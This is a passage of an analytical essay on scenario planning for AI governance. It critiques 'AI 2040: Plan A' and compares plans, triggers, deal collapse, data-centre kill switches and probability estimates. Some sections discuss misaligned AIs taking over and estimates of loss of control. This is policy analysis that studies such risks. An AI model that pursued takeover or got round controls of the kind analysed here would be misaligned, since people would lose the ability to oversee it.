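The signposts are the hardest part to get right. Dewar and his colleagues say that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from someone's attempt to mislead. Beijing might refuse a trial as a bargaining tactic, or accept one with no intention of signing anything, so the second signpost in the table is less reliable than it looks.

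Dewar notes that planners usually find it easier to think of shaping actions than hedges. Advocates may also neglect hedges because preparing for failure can look like a lack of faith in the plan. To find a hedge, a planner has to imagine that the assumption has already failed and ask what people would wish they had done earlier. The storylines for Plans B and C are useful starting points because they describe worlds in which a deal with China never happens.

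### Robust decision making

A list of assumptions shows where a plan could fail, but not whether a rival plan would do better under the same conditions. Robust decision making, another RAND method, adds that comparison. Lempert names assumption-based planning as one of the method's ingredients in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019).

The result of one application depended on what politicians would do. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. In 2002, Congress promised to help them pay claims from very large attacks if they offered the cover again. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, members wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. The answer depended partly on whether a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after an attack. If it would, getting more owners insured could save public money.

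The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the terrorism insurance law would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would pay nothing toward uninsured losses. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND instead varied that payment from 0 to 100 per cent of uninsured losses and ran its model on thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were how generous Congress would be and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of 2001. In the model, the law, which Congress renewed, saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. Almost any payment above zero would have changed the official estimate from a cost to a saving.

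Assuming that a legislature will do nothing is a political assumption, even if the official analysts thought they were leaving politics out. AI forecasts that hold today's laws constant make the same kind of assumption. But a result that holds under a wide range of conditions isn't necessarily likely. If there had been good reason to believe that Congress would pay nothing, the official answer would have been right, even if it covered only a small part of RAND's chart.

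In this method, analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the goals, options and uncertainties. They then run each option through a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. Next, they search the results for the conditions under which each option succeeds or fails. Finally, they compare the options and often add one that repairs a weakness. They repeat these four steps until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

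RAND used these steps on a 25-year plan by a water agency in southern California. In about 120 of 200 cases, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. The cause was a combination of three conditions: less rain, less rain soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The plan did reasonably well unless all three occurred together. An analyst who changed one assumption at a time would have missed this. Similarly, Plan A might survive either a hostile Congress or a cautious Beijing, but not both.

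Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in their study of economic growth and the environment, looked for a strategy that did reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most futures and by several standards of value. None of the fixed strategies they tried managed this. The most promising strategy instead set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, within a limit on costs. The researchers then asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the strategy against those. They also described the few futures in which it would still fail, so that decision-makers would know the risk they were taking.

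A team could work through a small grid of cases by hand, since nobody has a trustworthy model of AI and world politics to run thousands of times. An agreement might come in 2027, 2029, 2032 or never. It could cover just the two main powers, add the chip-producing countries, or include nearly every country, and its inspections could be weak or strong. That makes 19 cases, counting "never" once. The judgements would be rough, but readers could see in which cases the plan loses its advantage.

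### Where AI scenarios put the politics

Some writers on AI already vary the politics, but at different points in their scenarios. Political action can be an input the writer sets at the start, a branch where the story splits according to what governments do, or an ending that follows from earlier events. Treating it as an input can show what an agreement would change but not what would bring it about. A scenario that ends in political action can show a possible cause, though only along one path.

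In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote Plan A, treated political will as an input and sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much will there would be to carry them out. At the highest level, there is enough will for a strong international agreement. At lower levels, only the US government is willing to act, then only the leading AI company, then only a small group of its employees. This is useful for a safety researcher who can't change the amount of will but can choose work that would help at several levels. However, a single scale doesn't show what a government is willing to do. A government that sabotages China's data centres may have as much will as one that opens its own to Chinese inspectors.

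Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, vary the political response by describing four ways governments could respond to advanced AI. For each, they ask what would have to be true for it to work, how it could end well, and how the world could move from it to a safer one. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the ability to stop AI development and eventually use it. In the "US National Project", the American government races for control of AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another down by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The table shows how Barnett and Scher rate the risks.

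| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings favour the halt that Barnett and Scher advocate, but each rating seems to describe a scenario the world has already reached. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of a halt, yet this doesn't raise any of its risk ratings. A government that tries for a halt and fails will end up in one of the other scenarios, so the rating for trying should be worse than the rating for succeeding.

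The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends this kind of work because it can show which path to success depends on the fewest conditions. By that measure it ranks the halt first. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for the national project, including keeping the lead, avoiding war and preventing a power grab. But the number of conditions matters less than how likely they are. Seven independent conditions with a 90 per cent chance each will all hold about 48 per cent of the time, which is much better than one condition with a 10 per cent chance. Barnett and Scher also think some of the seven look very difficult, which is a stronger argument than the count.

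The Centre for Future Generations treats political action as an input to its scenarios. The team chose nine yes-or-no factors from a list of 25, keeping those that mattered for decisions and were as independent as possible. Of the 512 possible combinations, it discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example, it ruled out any scenario in which the United States and China are in an arms race but AI cannot automate AI research. That ruling removes 128 combinations and is debatable, because governments can start racing towards a technology they only expect to exist.

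In looking for independent factors, the team also removed most of the causes of an agreement. It had considered a public backlash in which more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress. It left this out of the final nine factors because it saw the backlash as making an agreement more likely, not as a separate factor. The resulting set is tidier, but someone who wants to know how an agreement could come about would need the factors the team dropped.

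The British scenarios also use political action as an input, but they place it on a scale. In 2023, the Government Office for Science defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which makes 32 combinations. Analysts cut these to 13 coherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. *AI Scenarios 2030* scores each of six uncertainties, including global cooperation, from 1 to 5.

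At the lowest score for cooperation, rivalry over AI leads to fragmentation and conflict. At the highest, countries still compete and militarise AI, but they agree on shared standards for governing it. The scale therefore stops well short of the cooperation in Plan A, even though Plan A's deal is signed in 2029. Cooperation is also weak in the one scenario where AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. If a department's policy fails in that scenario, the department can't tell whether the powerful AI or the rivalry caused the failure. It could find out by writing a variant with the same AI and more cooperation, and the Office encourages departments to develop more specific scenarios of their own.

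### How likely does an agreement have to be?

Once a team has varied the politics, it still has to choose a policy. Suppose that policy X yields 90 points of benefit if there is an agreement and 10 if there isn't. Policy Y yields 60 with an agreement and 35 without. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the probability of an agreement, then:

Expected benefit of X = 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 80*p*

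Expected benefit of Y = 60*p* + 35(1 − *p*) = 35 + 25*p*

X is better when 55*p* is more than 25, that is, when an agreement is more than about 45 per cent likely. People who disagree about the probability may not need to settle their argument, because someone who puts it at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent should both choose Y.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. The table keeps Y the same and changes X.

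| X with an agreement | X without one | X is better if an agreement is more likely than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 10 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | −500 | 36% |

The Plan A authors' individual estimates for their deal, 3 to 15 per cent, all fall below the first threshold and above the second. So knowing that a plan is unlikely to succeed, or that it would save the world if it did, isn't enough to decide whether to attempt it. The third row shows why the result without an agreement needs as much attention as the result with one. If a failed attempt could do serious damage, for example by exposing secrets to a rival, even an enormous benefit doesn't justify an attempt with little chance of success.

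So far, the chance of an agreement has been the same under both policies, but advocates of a bold plan often say that pursuing it makes an agreement more likely. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent under Y, making Y worth 42.5 points. With the original payoffs, X is better if it raises the chance above about 41 per cent. An advocate who answers doubts about a deal with "not with that attitude" is in effect claiming an increase of that size, and should explain what would cause it.

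A third policy, Z, may be better than both X and Y. Suppose Z lays the groundwork for an agreement but keeps a domestic programme going in case there isn't one, and yields 80 with an agreement and 30 without. Z is then the best of the three for any probability of agreement between 20 and 67 per cent. Planners who don't want to use probabilities can instead compare regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available one. Z does best on this measure too, with a maximum regret of 10 points, compared with 25 for X and 30 for Y. A planner who only wanted the best worst case would still choose Y, so which policy is most "robust" depends on the criterion used.

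Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, makes a similar argument about how capable AI will become. In the post that Zvi reproduces, he says he has no idea whether AI will stay a fairly normal technology or become superintelligent by about 2030, so he supports secure hardware, pandemic protection and other defensive technology, which he thinks are worth having either way. Zvi agrees that these are good things to do but thinks they won't be enough if superintelligence arrives, which is the future with the highest stakes. Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about relying on defence, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

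### Triggers agreed in advance

Groups that can't agree on a policy now may be able to agree on what would change their minds. The California water agency did something like this when it made its plan adaptive. Every five years, it would compare projected supply with demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. This change alone cut the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. The version the agency chose, which also included more recycling and more stored water, cut it to 25. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests a similar mechanism for climate policy, a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

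Buterin's list of triggers, from July 2026, would do this for a slowdown of AI. The triggers include unemployment above 25 per cent, super-pandemics and "something involving slaughterbots", meaning small autonomous weapons. He thinks both sides could accept the bargain, because people who consider the dangers overhyped expect that the triggers won't occur, while people who worry about AI expect that they will. The side that turned out to be right would then have a stronger claim to be heard.

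Zvi doubts that anyone would honour the bargain, and he also asks who would make it. The water agency could bind itself because it both monitored the threshold and controlled the response, but no single person or body can sign for everyone who opposes a slowdown. Buterin suggests that Elon Musk could rebuild Twitter as a place to find and make such bargains, though he admits this is probably naive.

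The Centre for Future Generations had a similar doubt about AI companies' own safety thresholds. One of its 25 factors was a leading company crossing a threshold that should, in theory, force it to pause. The team was very unsure whether the company would pause or find a way to carry on.

A trigger is harder to ignore when it takes effect automatically unless someone stops it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a party that thought Iran was in serious breach could notify the UN Security Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions over the objections of Russia and China. Legislatures can weaken their own triggers more easily. In 2011, the US Congress passed a law that would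 cut spending automatically if its members failed to agree on a budget plan. They didn't agree, so the cuts began in 2013, but Congress then loosened the limits several times.

Buterin's triggers would also have to meet Dewar's standard for signposts. Unemployment is easy to measure, but it can be high for reasons unrelated to AI, as in the United States in 1933, when it reached about 25 per cent. AI could also take over AI research before it displaced most workers, in which case this trigger would come too late. People could disagree about whether "something involving slaughterbots" had happened.

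Some preparations have to begin long before a crisis. If work on Plan A's inspection equipment started only after a super-pandemic, governments wouldn't have it when they needed it. Governments could set a low trigger, or none, for building the equipment, and a much higher one for stopping training. Countries can likewise build Barnett and Scher's off switch, the ability to halt AI, before they agree on whether to use it.

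## What happens if the agreement is only partly adopted or breaks down?

AI 2040: Plan A has side branches in which the deal fails after governments have signed it. These branches are the part of the document that most resembles a stress test, although the authors chose the failures themselves.

In one branch, regulators approve a dangerous AI. The inspections work, but officials defer too much to the companies they oversee and underestimate the risk because they want the project to succeed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that publishing research should help, because rival companies would have the knowledge and the motive to argue that a system is unsafe. He doesn't think any plan for building superintelligence can remove this risk, and he says anyone who finds it too great should prefer Plan S, the complete halt.

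In another branch, the deal dissolves. Kokotajlo sketched one way this could happen. After several good years, a very pro-AI US president takes office. Alignment research has made real progress, and some American companies say they can see a safe path to superintelligence. China, Russia and Europe aren't convinced, but the Americans go ahead. The story is believable partly because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish or malicious.

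In a third, China cheats. The authors put the chance that its secret project succeeds below 10 per cent and conclude that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain even if the project failed. But China would slow America down just by signing. Cheating adds a small chance of winning, plus a head start if the deal collapses for other reasons, and it risks ending a deal that suits China. The less China expects the deal to last, the more that head start is worth and the more attractive cheating becomes.

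Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should also expect the big companies, which have far more computing power, to get there within months if nobody stops them. That is a good argument for having some deal, but it also means that a deal would be hardest to police when it was most needed, because a small hidden project could succeed.

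### Dry tinder

If the deal ended after a few years, the race would resume closer to superintelligence than where it had stopped, because companies would have spent those years building data centres. For example, Kokotajlo says developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, calls this build-up "dry tinder". He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with flammable structures for studying the fire. The plan holds back progress in software from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing. By the authors' own estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With *C* times as much computing power:

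Speed-up ≈ 5^(log₁₀ *C*)

The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Deal ends in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

The second row extrapolates far from a rough rule, so it deserves less weight than the first. Kokotajlo's month corresponds to about 35 times as much computing power, within his range of 10 to 100 times, so he and Davidson roughly agree about the size of the problem.

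Published methods, as well as computing power, could speed up a race if the agreement broke down. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that left the deal could start using the banned methods at once. Many more countries and companies would also be able to race, and each would have a reason to start first if it feared that another was about to.

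How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, the deal could create the danger it was meant to avoid. The next table uses invented risks of catastrophe for two people who disagree about how great that danger would be without a deal.

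| | Pessimist | Optimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 60% | 10% |
| A deal that lasts | 15% | 5% |
| A deal that collapses | 80% | 40% |
| The deal reduces risk if its chance of collapse is below | 69% | 14% |

The last row is the gap between the first and second risks divided by the gap between the second and third. Plan A gives the deal a roughly even chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If serious impairment counts as collapse, the pessimist should sign the deal but the optimist should not.

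Kokotajlo thinks a collapse would leave the world no worse off than if nobody had made a deal. If he is right, the third risk can't be higher than the first, and the deal is worth making even if it will probably collapse. But his view depends on governments destroying the new computers.

### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The kill switches and foreign sites are meant to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Kokotajlo wants their use to be bloodless enough to serve as an "off-ramp from World War III", but too expensive for any government to resort to over a tariff dispute.

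Davidson's main worry is that no government would attack a rival's data centres. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also protect a government that broke the deal. If the United States started racing, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the Americans from quickly rebuilding, and by the 2030s those would make up most of the physical economy.

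Mutual destruction would also weaken China relative to the United States. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. But countries also keep some chips in storage, out of their rivals' reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. After mutual destruction, the American share would be 80 per cent and the Chinese share 8 per cent.

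Kokotajlo accepts that other countries might be "too chicken" to act against his pro-AI president, especially if superintelligence looked probably safe. He thinks even this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several slower years to prepare and because countries that were really frightened would have destroyed the data centres. The first reason is sound. The second assumes that countries would fail to act only if they weren't frightened enough, but they might also hold back because they had too much to lose. A government that would wreck its economy to prevent a 50 per cent chance of disaster might not do so for a 15 per cent chance. The economic cost of acting also rises every year as the economy comes to depend on AI, so the threat to act is least credible when the potential for a rapid advance in AI is greatest.

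Friedman objects to the vulnerability of the data centres itself. Friedman calls data centres that a rival can easily destroy "valuable economic hostages" and expects them to invite pre-emption, seizure, sabotage and hasty destruction in a false alarm. Nuclear weapons on submarines, by contrast, can survive an attack, which reduces the pressure to fire first.

His point about pre-emption needs a qualification, because destroying American computers in Mongolia wouldn't stop the Americans from destroying Chinese ones in Canada, whereas a nuclear first strike can destroy the missiles that would have struck back. Striking first makes sense mainly for a country that would suffer less than its rival if both lost their computers. The LessWrong critic thinks this could be China, if its economy relied less on AI chips. Going by the storage figures, it could be the United States. The more general danger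 is that a government expecting to lose its data centres within days has a reason to use them to race to superintelligence while it still can.

A false alarm is also more likely with AI than with missiles. Both sides know that radar can detect a launch. For AI, the critic says, the equivalent would be a consensus among experts known for disagreeing. Kokotajlo proposes that data centres publish their activity in real time, so that rivals would quickly notice anything strange. They would still have to agree on what it meant, and they would have little time to do so if an intelligence explosion took two weeks.

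Davidson suggests that very reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for a human to approve. This would overcome a leader's hesitation, but a machine that acts alone needs an unmistakable signal, and the critic says none exists. It would also contradict Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen, as Bessent described it, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

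### Freezing chips instead

Davidson would rather governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, anyone who wanted more computing power would need years to build it. A staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that helped with the scenario, favours a similar plan and wrote in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion that it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

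Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version "a very reasonable alternative". He still prefers more chips, because nobody can take back an algorithm and because spare computing power lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, AIs that reason in readable text may need ten times as much computing power as AIs that reason in a form people can't read. A reader of Forethought's post added that software progress is less predictable, since someone might suddenly find a much more efficient way to train AI.

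Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he has a good argument for starting with software. If that goes badly, governments can allow more data centres later, whereas they can't easily reverse a decision to start with data centres if nobody is willing to destroy them. Plan A's preference for chips therefore depends at least as much on the political judgement that leaders would use the kill switches as on a technical judgement.

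### Half a deal

Governments may also adopt only the parts they like. Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, isn't very worried about this. In a comment that Zvi reproduces, he calls the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". He thinks verification and very strong transparency would help a lot on their own, and that a poor version of the plan could develop into a better one.

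The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general reason for caution in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They showed that when an economy needs several conditions to hold at once to work as well as it can, and one of them fails and can't be fixed, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily help and may do harm. Suppose a monopoly owns a polluting factory and keeps output low to charge high prices, which also limits pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but can't tax pollution, output rises and the air gets worse.

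The theory shows that nobody can assume part of a good package is better than nothing without checking which parts depend on one another. It doesn't show that a partial package is usually worse than nothing. Several parts of Plan A depend on one another, so this check is needed there.

| Governments keep | Governments drop | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in computing power | The means to destroy new data centres | A later race that is faster than the one they prevented |
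| Published research | Limits on training | More companies and countries able to race |
| Limits on computing power | Published research | Little progress on alignment, as in some of the wargames |
| Monitoring of data centres | Privacy protections | Governments that can read most of what people ask AIs |

Greenblatt is probably right about lower-quality implementation. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of chips instead of 99, hidden projects would be more dangerous, but the deal would still restrain the largest ones. This doesn't hold if a whole part of the deal is missing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that transparency might be worth giving up several years of slowdown, because regulators would make much better decisions. That is plausible if the slowdown shrinks from ten years to six, but if there is no slowdown, publishing everything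 mostly helps the competitors.

Governments have more reason to drop the privacy protections than any other part of the agreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says that surveillance was one of the most common objections to Plan A, and he responds to people who see an "Orwellian dystopia" in any effort to track chips. The LessWrong critic has a narrower complaint about access to what the chips process.

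Plan A would let some AI services run without keeping any record of their users' requests. The critic says this full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. Plan A would also ban new advanced models that people can download and run on their own machines. A country that left the deal could lose its data centres, but the critic finds no comparable penalty for a government that stayed in and read its citizens' conversations. The critic concludes that the privacy rules are "completely detachable" and that governments would drop them.

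Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work with far more private computing and without the ban on downloadable models. He conceded that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether this wasn't also true of the other plans. It probably is, but Plan A would make the switch easier because governments would already have installed the monitoring equipment.

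A supporter of Plan S took the argument further in the same discussion, saying that for any plan that limits everyone's power, there is a similar plan that also gives more power to the people carrying it out, and they will always prefer the second. One reply was that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a group of governments, some of them democracies, is much less bad than a single dictator. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why two governments that both wanted to read the data would keep a rule against it. If engineers can build equipment that checks for training runs without seeing anyone's text, it would be harder to drop than a promise.

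This also casts doubt on Greenblatt's hope that a poor version would improve. Governments would probably fix weaknesses that worried them, such as unreliable chip counts, but they would have little reason to fix one that gave them more power.

### What is left if politics reverses?

The narrow duties in Friedman's gradual alternative could include notifying each other of certain events and admitting inspectors to declared civilian data centres. The reversible concessions could include looser export controls. Third parties would settle disputes, and a government that wanted to leave would have to give notice. Plan A would be a possible but distant endpoint.

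If a new leader abandoned one of these duties, the others might remain in force, and the country would still have its trained inspectors and domestic laws. A notice period helps less if a country can suspend its obligations as soon as it gives notice. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, but the United States suspended its obligations when it gave notice in February 2019, and Russia did the same. To be useful, a notice period for AI would have to keep inspectors in the data centres until it ended.

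Friedman's gradual approach loses little when politics reverses, partly because it has not restrained much. It does not stop computing power from growing, and if the forecast of around 2030 is right, superintelligence may arrive before the small steps add up to a limit on anything important. The approach therefore suits someone who expects to have decades. Someone who shares Plan A's timeline could still use it to prepare for a larger deal, but not as a substitute for one.

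Plan S better addresses the risk that computing power builds up before an agreement collapses. If the halt also covers chip production, its collapse would return the world to roughly where it stopped, without a hundred times as much computing power. In the launch discussion, one of the AI Futures Project's writers said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo doubts that a halt would last. He also worries that a hidden project would gain on the others while they stood still, whereas under Plan A the open projects can stay ahead of it.

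People would also need to use the time well, and a halt would rule out Plan A's workforce of expert-level AIs. One supporter suggested enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people could work on the problem. The writer replied that doing this for most of the world would be almost impossible within 30 years, much longer than the authors expect a halt to last.

Zvi reports that Nate Soares of MIRI doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might lead to Plan S by producing evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether. Accumulated computing power would make that change harder, since leaders who switched in 2035 would have to lock up far more of it than leaders who had stopped in 2029.

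The table compares what each approach would leave behind if the politics turned against it in 2033.

| Approach | What would make a new race more dangerous | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A, with the new computers destroyed | Published methods, more countries able to use them | Several years of alignment research, experienced regulators |
| Plan A, with the new computers intact | The same, plus about 100 times the computing power | The same, but with much less time to use it |
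| Slow software, no new chips | Better methods that nobody can take back | Some alignment research, years of warning before new data centres open |
| Gradual steps | Whatever companies have built in the meantime | Laws, inspectors and hotlines that may survive |
| Plan S, including chip production | Any hidden project that kept going | Few new chips, though little experience with stronger AI |

The large gap between the first two rows is a reason to consider changing Plan A. Governments could allow more computing power only after rehearsals in which each side switched off some of the other's new data centres for a day. A rehearsal couldn't prove that a leader would accept the full losses in a crisis. But if one side refused to take part in 2031, or the switches failed, both could stop building while there was still relatively little to destroy.

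## How should a probability attached to a scenario be read?

The importance of Plan A's possible breakdowns depends on how likely they are and how likely governments are to adopt the plan. Plan A's team has published estimates of both, which are easy to mix up. In the first version of his guide, Hamamoto presented 42 per cent as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success. He later corrected this, because the figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the US government attempts Plan A. The chance that governments carry out the plan is estimated separately, at 3 to 15 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the chance of getting both Plan A and a great future is about 4 per cent.

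### The published estimates

| Estimate | Event | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–15% | Plan A happens | Five of the six authors, individually |
| 5–20% | "Plan A, or something like it" happens | Kokotajlo, recalling the authors' estimates |
| About 48% | The deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, if there is one | The authors' analysis, as Friedman reports it |
| About 15% | "Total catastrophe", if governments do Plan A | Kokotajlo, recalling the authors' estimates |
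| 19–30% | Misaligned AIs take over, under Plan A | The authors, individually |
| 42% | A great future, if the US attempts Plan A from early 2029 | Lifland |

The estimates of 3–15, 19–30 and 42 per cent come from a supplement in which Lifland compares the plans. Lifland calls the numbers "rough best guesses" and says the recommendation doesn't depend on the exact values.

The first two estimates can both be right, because the second event includes the first. The supplement defines Plan A as a verified international slowdown plus total research transparency. A deal that relied on several independent auditors instead of published research wouldn't meet that definition, but many people would call it something like Plan A. The range for the broader event should therefore be at least as high. A simpler explanation is probably closer to the truth. Kokotajlo was recalling "quick numbers that we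 each threw out" in the middle of a long interview, and he may have been a few points off.

The 48 per cent figure comes from Friedman. A member of the team has separately put the chance of the deal dissolving or becoming significantly degraded by 2040 at about 50 per cent. The two figures agree quite well. If the deal had the same chance of failing every year, 48 per cent over ten years would mean about 6.3 per cent a year, and 51 per cent over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. At that rate, only 27 per cent of deals would last 20 years, which matters because the plan lets the pause continue until alignment is solved. The yearly risk probably wouldn't be constant, though, since later presidents have the weakest reasons to stay in the deal during its first few years.

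The 15 per cent figure is the hardest to trace. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, "I think we say something like 15%", and compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, which would put the risk at one in six, or about 17 per cent. But the authors' individual estimates of takeover by misaligned AIs are all higher, at 19 to 30 per cent. If a takeover is a catastrophe, a catastrophe should be at least as likely as a takeover. Perhaps Kokotajlo thinks that some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe. Otherwise the higher range is better to use, because the authors wrote it down.

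Greenblatt (2025) sorted plans by political will and estimated a still lower risk of AI takeover, 7 per cent, for a "Plan A", and 75 per cent for a "Plan E" in which almost nobody makes an effort. His Plan A also gained about ten years, but he assumed the political will for it. The estimated risk should be lower for a plan with lasting support than for one that a government merely attempts.

### Five guesses are not a confidence interval

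The range of 3 to 15 per cent runs from the lowest of five people's guesses to the highest. It is not a confidence interval, though it looks like one. Statisticians calculate a confidence interval by a method that captures the true value a known share of the time, such as 95 per cent, and more data usually narrows it. Asking more people can only widen a range of guesses or leave it unchanged, so this one could not have shrunk if Halstead, the sixth author, had given an estimate. If the team had asked Friedman, the range might well have started below 3 per cent.

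A range can also suggest wider disagreement than there is, because it doesn't show where the individual estimates fall. The range given for Plan D, the race to superintelligence, is 25 to 50 per cent. Hamamoto lists the five estimates behind it, and four are between 25 and 30 per cent, while Larsen's is 50.

A reader also cannot treat the highest estimates from all the ranges, or the lowest, as one person's view. The highest estimates for Plans A, B, C and D, and for the version of Plan C with domestic regulation, add up to 125 per cent. Only one of these plans can happen, so one person's estimates for them should not total more than 100 per cent.

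Even close agreement among the five authors would be limited evidence, because they spent months discussing the same drafts and using the same models and so would tend to share mistakes. Their estimates are most useful as a statement of what they believe. For example, they show what the AI Futures Project means by calling the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

### The story and the class of outcomes

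Each of these percentages is an estimate of the chance of a class of outcomes, not of events following the story in AI 2040: Plan A. The class includes deals signed in 2028 or 2031 and data centres in countries other than Canada and Mongolia. The story has far more than twenty incidental details, and even twenty with an 80 per cent chance each would all come true only about 1 per cent of the time.

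The distinction applies to the quality of the outcome as well as its likelihood. In the story, Plan A succeeds, though Hamamoto notes that it works imperfectly even there, and only just in time. A real government could adopt the plan and carry it out worse. Lifland's 42 per cent is a median across good and bad implementations of the plan, whereas Kokotajlo said alignment would probably be solved "if we do Plan A really well". A reader who combines the likelihood of the whole class with the story's happy ending will overrate the plan.

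The reverse mistake is to reject a whole class of scenarios because one story from it is unlikely. If a critic shows that Canadians would never host Chinese data centres, that rules out the story as written, but it eliminates only those deals in the class that depend on Canada.

### Multiplying the conditions

Adoption depends on the first five of the six political events listed earlier, from the president's choice of the deal to the consent of third countries. If each has a 60 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is:

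0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 8%

A plan can be unlikely even when each of its conditions is more likely than not, because the probabilities are multiplied together. The result is also very sensitive to those probabilities. Five conditions at 50 per cent each give about 3 per cent, and five at 68 per cent give about 15 per cent. Authors at opposite ends of the published range might therefore differ by only 18 points on each condition.

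But independence is a poor assumption here, because a frightening accident could make the president, Congress and the Chinese leadership more willing at the same time. The table keeps the overall probability of each condition at 60 per cent and changes only how the conditions are related.

| How the conditions are related | Chance that all five hold |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 8% |
| Half the time the political mood is good and each has a 90% chance, otherwise each has 30% | 30% |
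| All five always hold or fail together | 60% |
| Two of them pull in opposite directions as strongly as possible, the rest independent | 4% |

The last row is a real possibility for Plan A. A growing American lead would give China more reason to want a deal and the United States less, so the two governments might seldom want one at the same time.

Alternative routes also raise the total chance of a deal. A deal might follow from domestic regulation in both countries, without the sequence of events in the scenario. If each route had an independent 8 per cent chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 15 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route gives the chance of that route only, so a critic who treats the result as the chance of a deal is assuming that no other route exists.

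The best-known recent example of this arithmetic in AI forecasting concerns technology more than politics. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a forecasting contest, divided the arrival of transformative AI into ten necessary steps, including inventing the algorithms (60 per cent), building cheap and capable robots (60 per cent) and avoiding derailment by war (70 per cent). Multiplying all ten probabilities gave 0.4 per cent. The contest required, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so a superhuman but expensive AI would not have counted.

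Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, which is the right method but hard to apply. Someone estimating how likely companies are to build enough chips has to imagine a world that already has the algorithms and can run them cheaply, where investors would be desperate to pay for factories. A forecaster who slips back to thinking about today's world counts the same doubts several times.

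The same mistake is easy to make with Plan A. The Netherlands might refuse today to let Chinese auditors into its chipmaking-equipment company, but the probability should reflect what it would do after the United States and China had both signed and were pressing it to agree.

A policy with a 10 per cent chance of adoption and a 52 per cent chance of lasting ten years without serious damage has about a 5 per cent chance of both. Across the paper's range for adoption, the combined chance runs from 1.6 to 7.8 per cent.

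### Does the 15 per cent include collapse?

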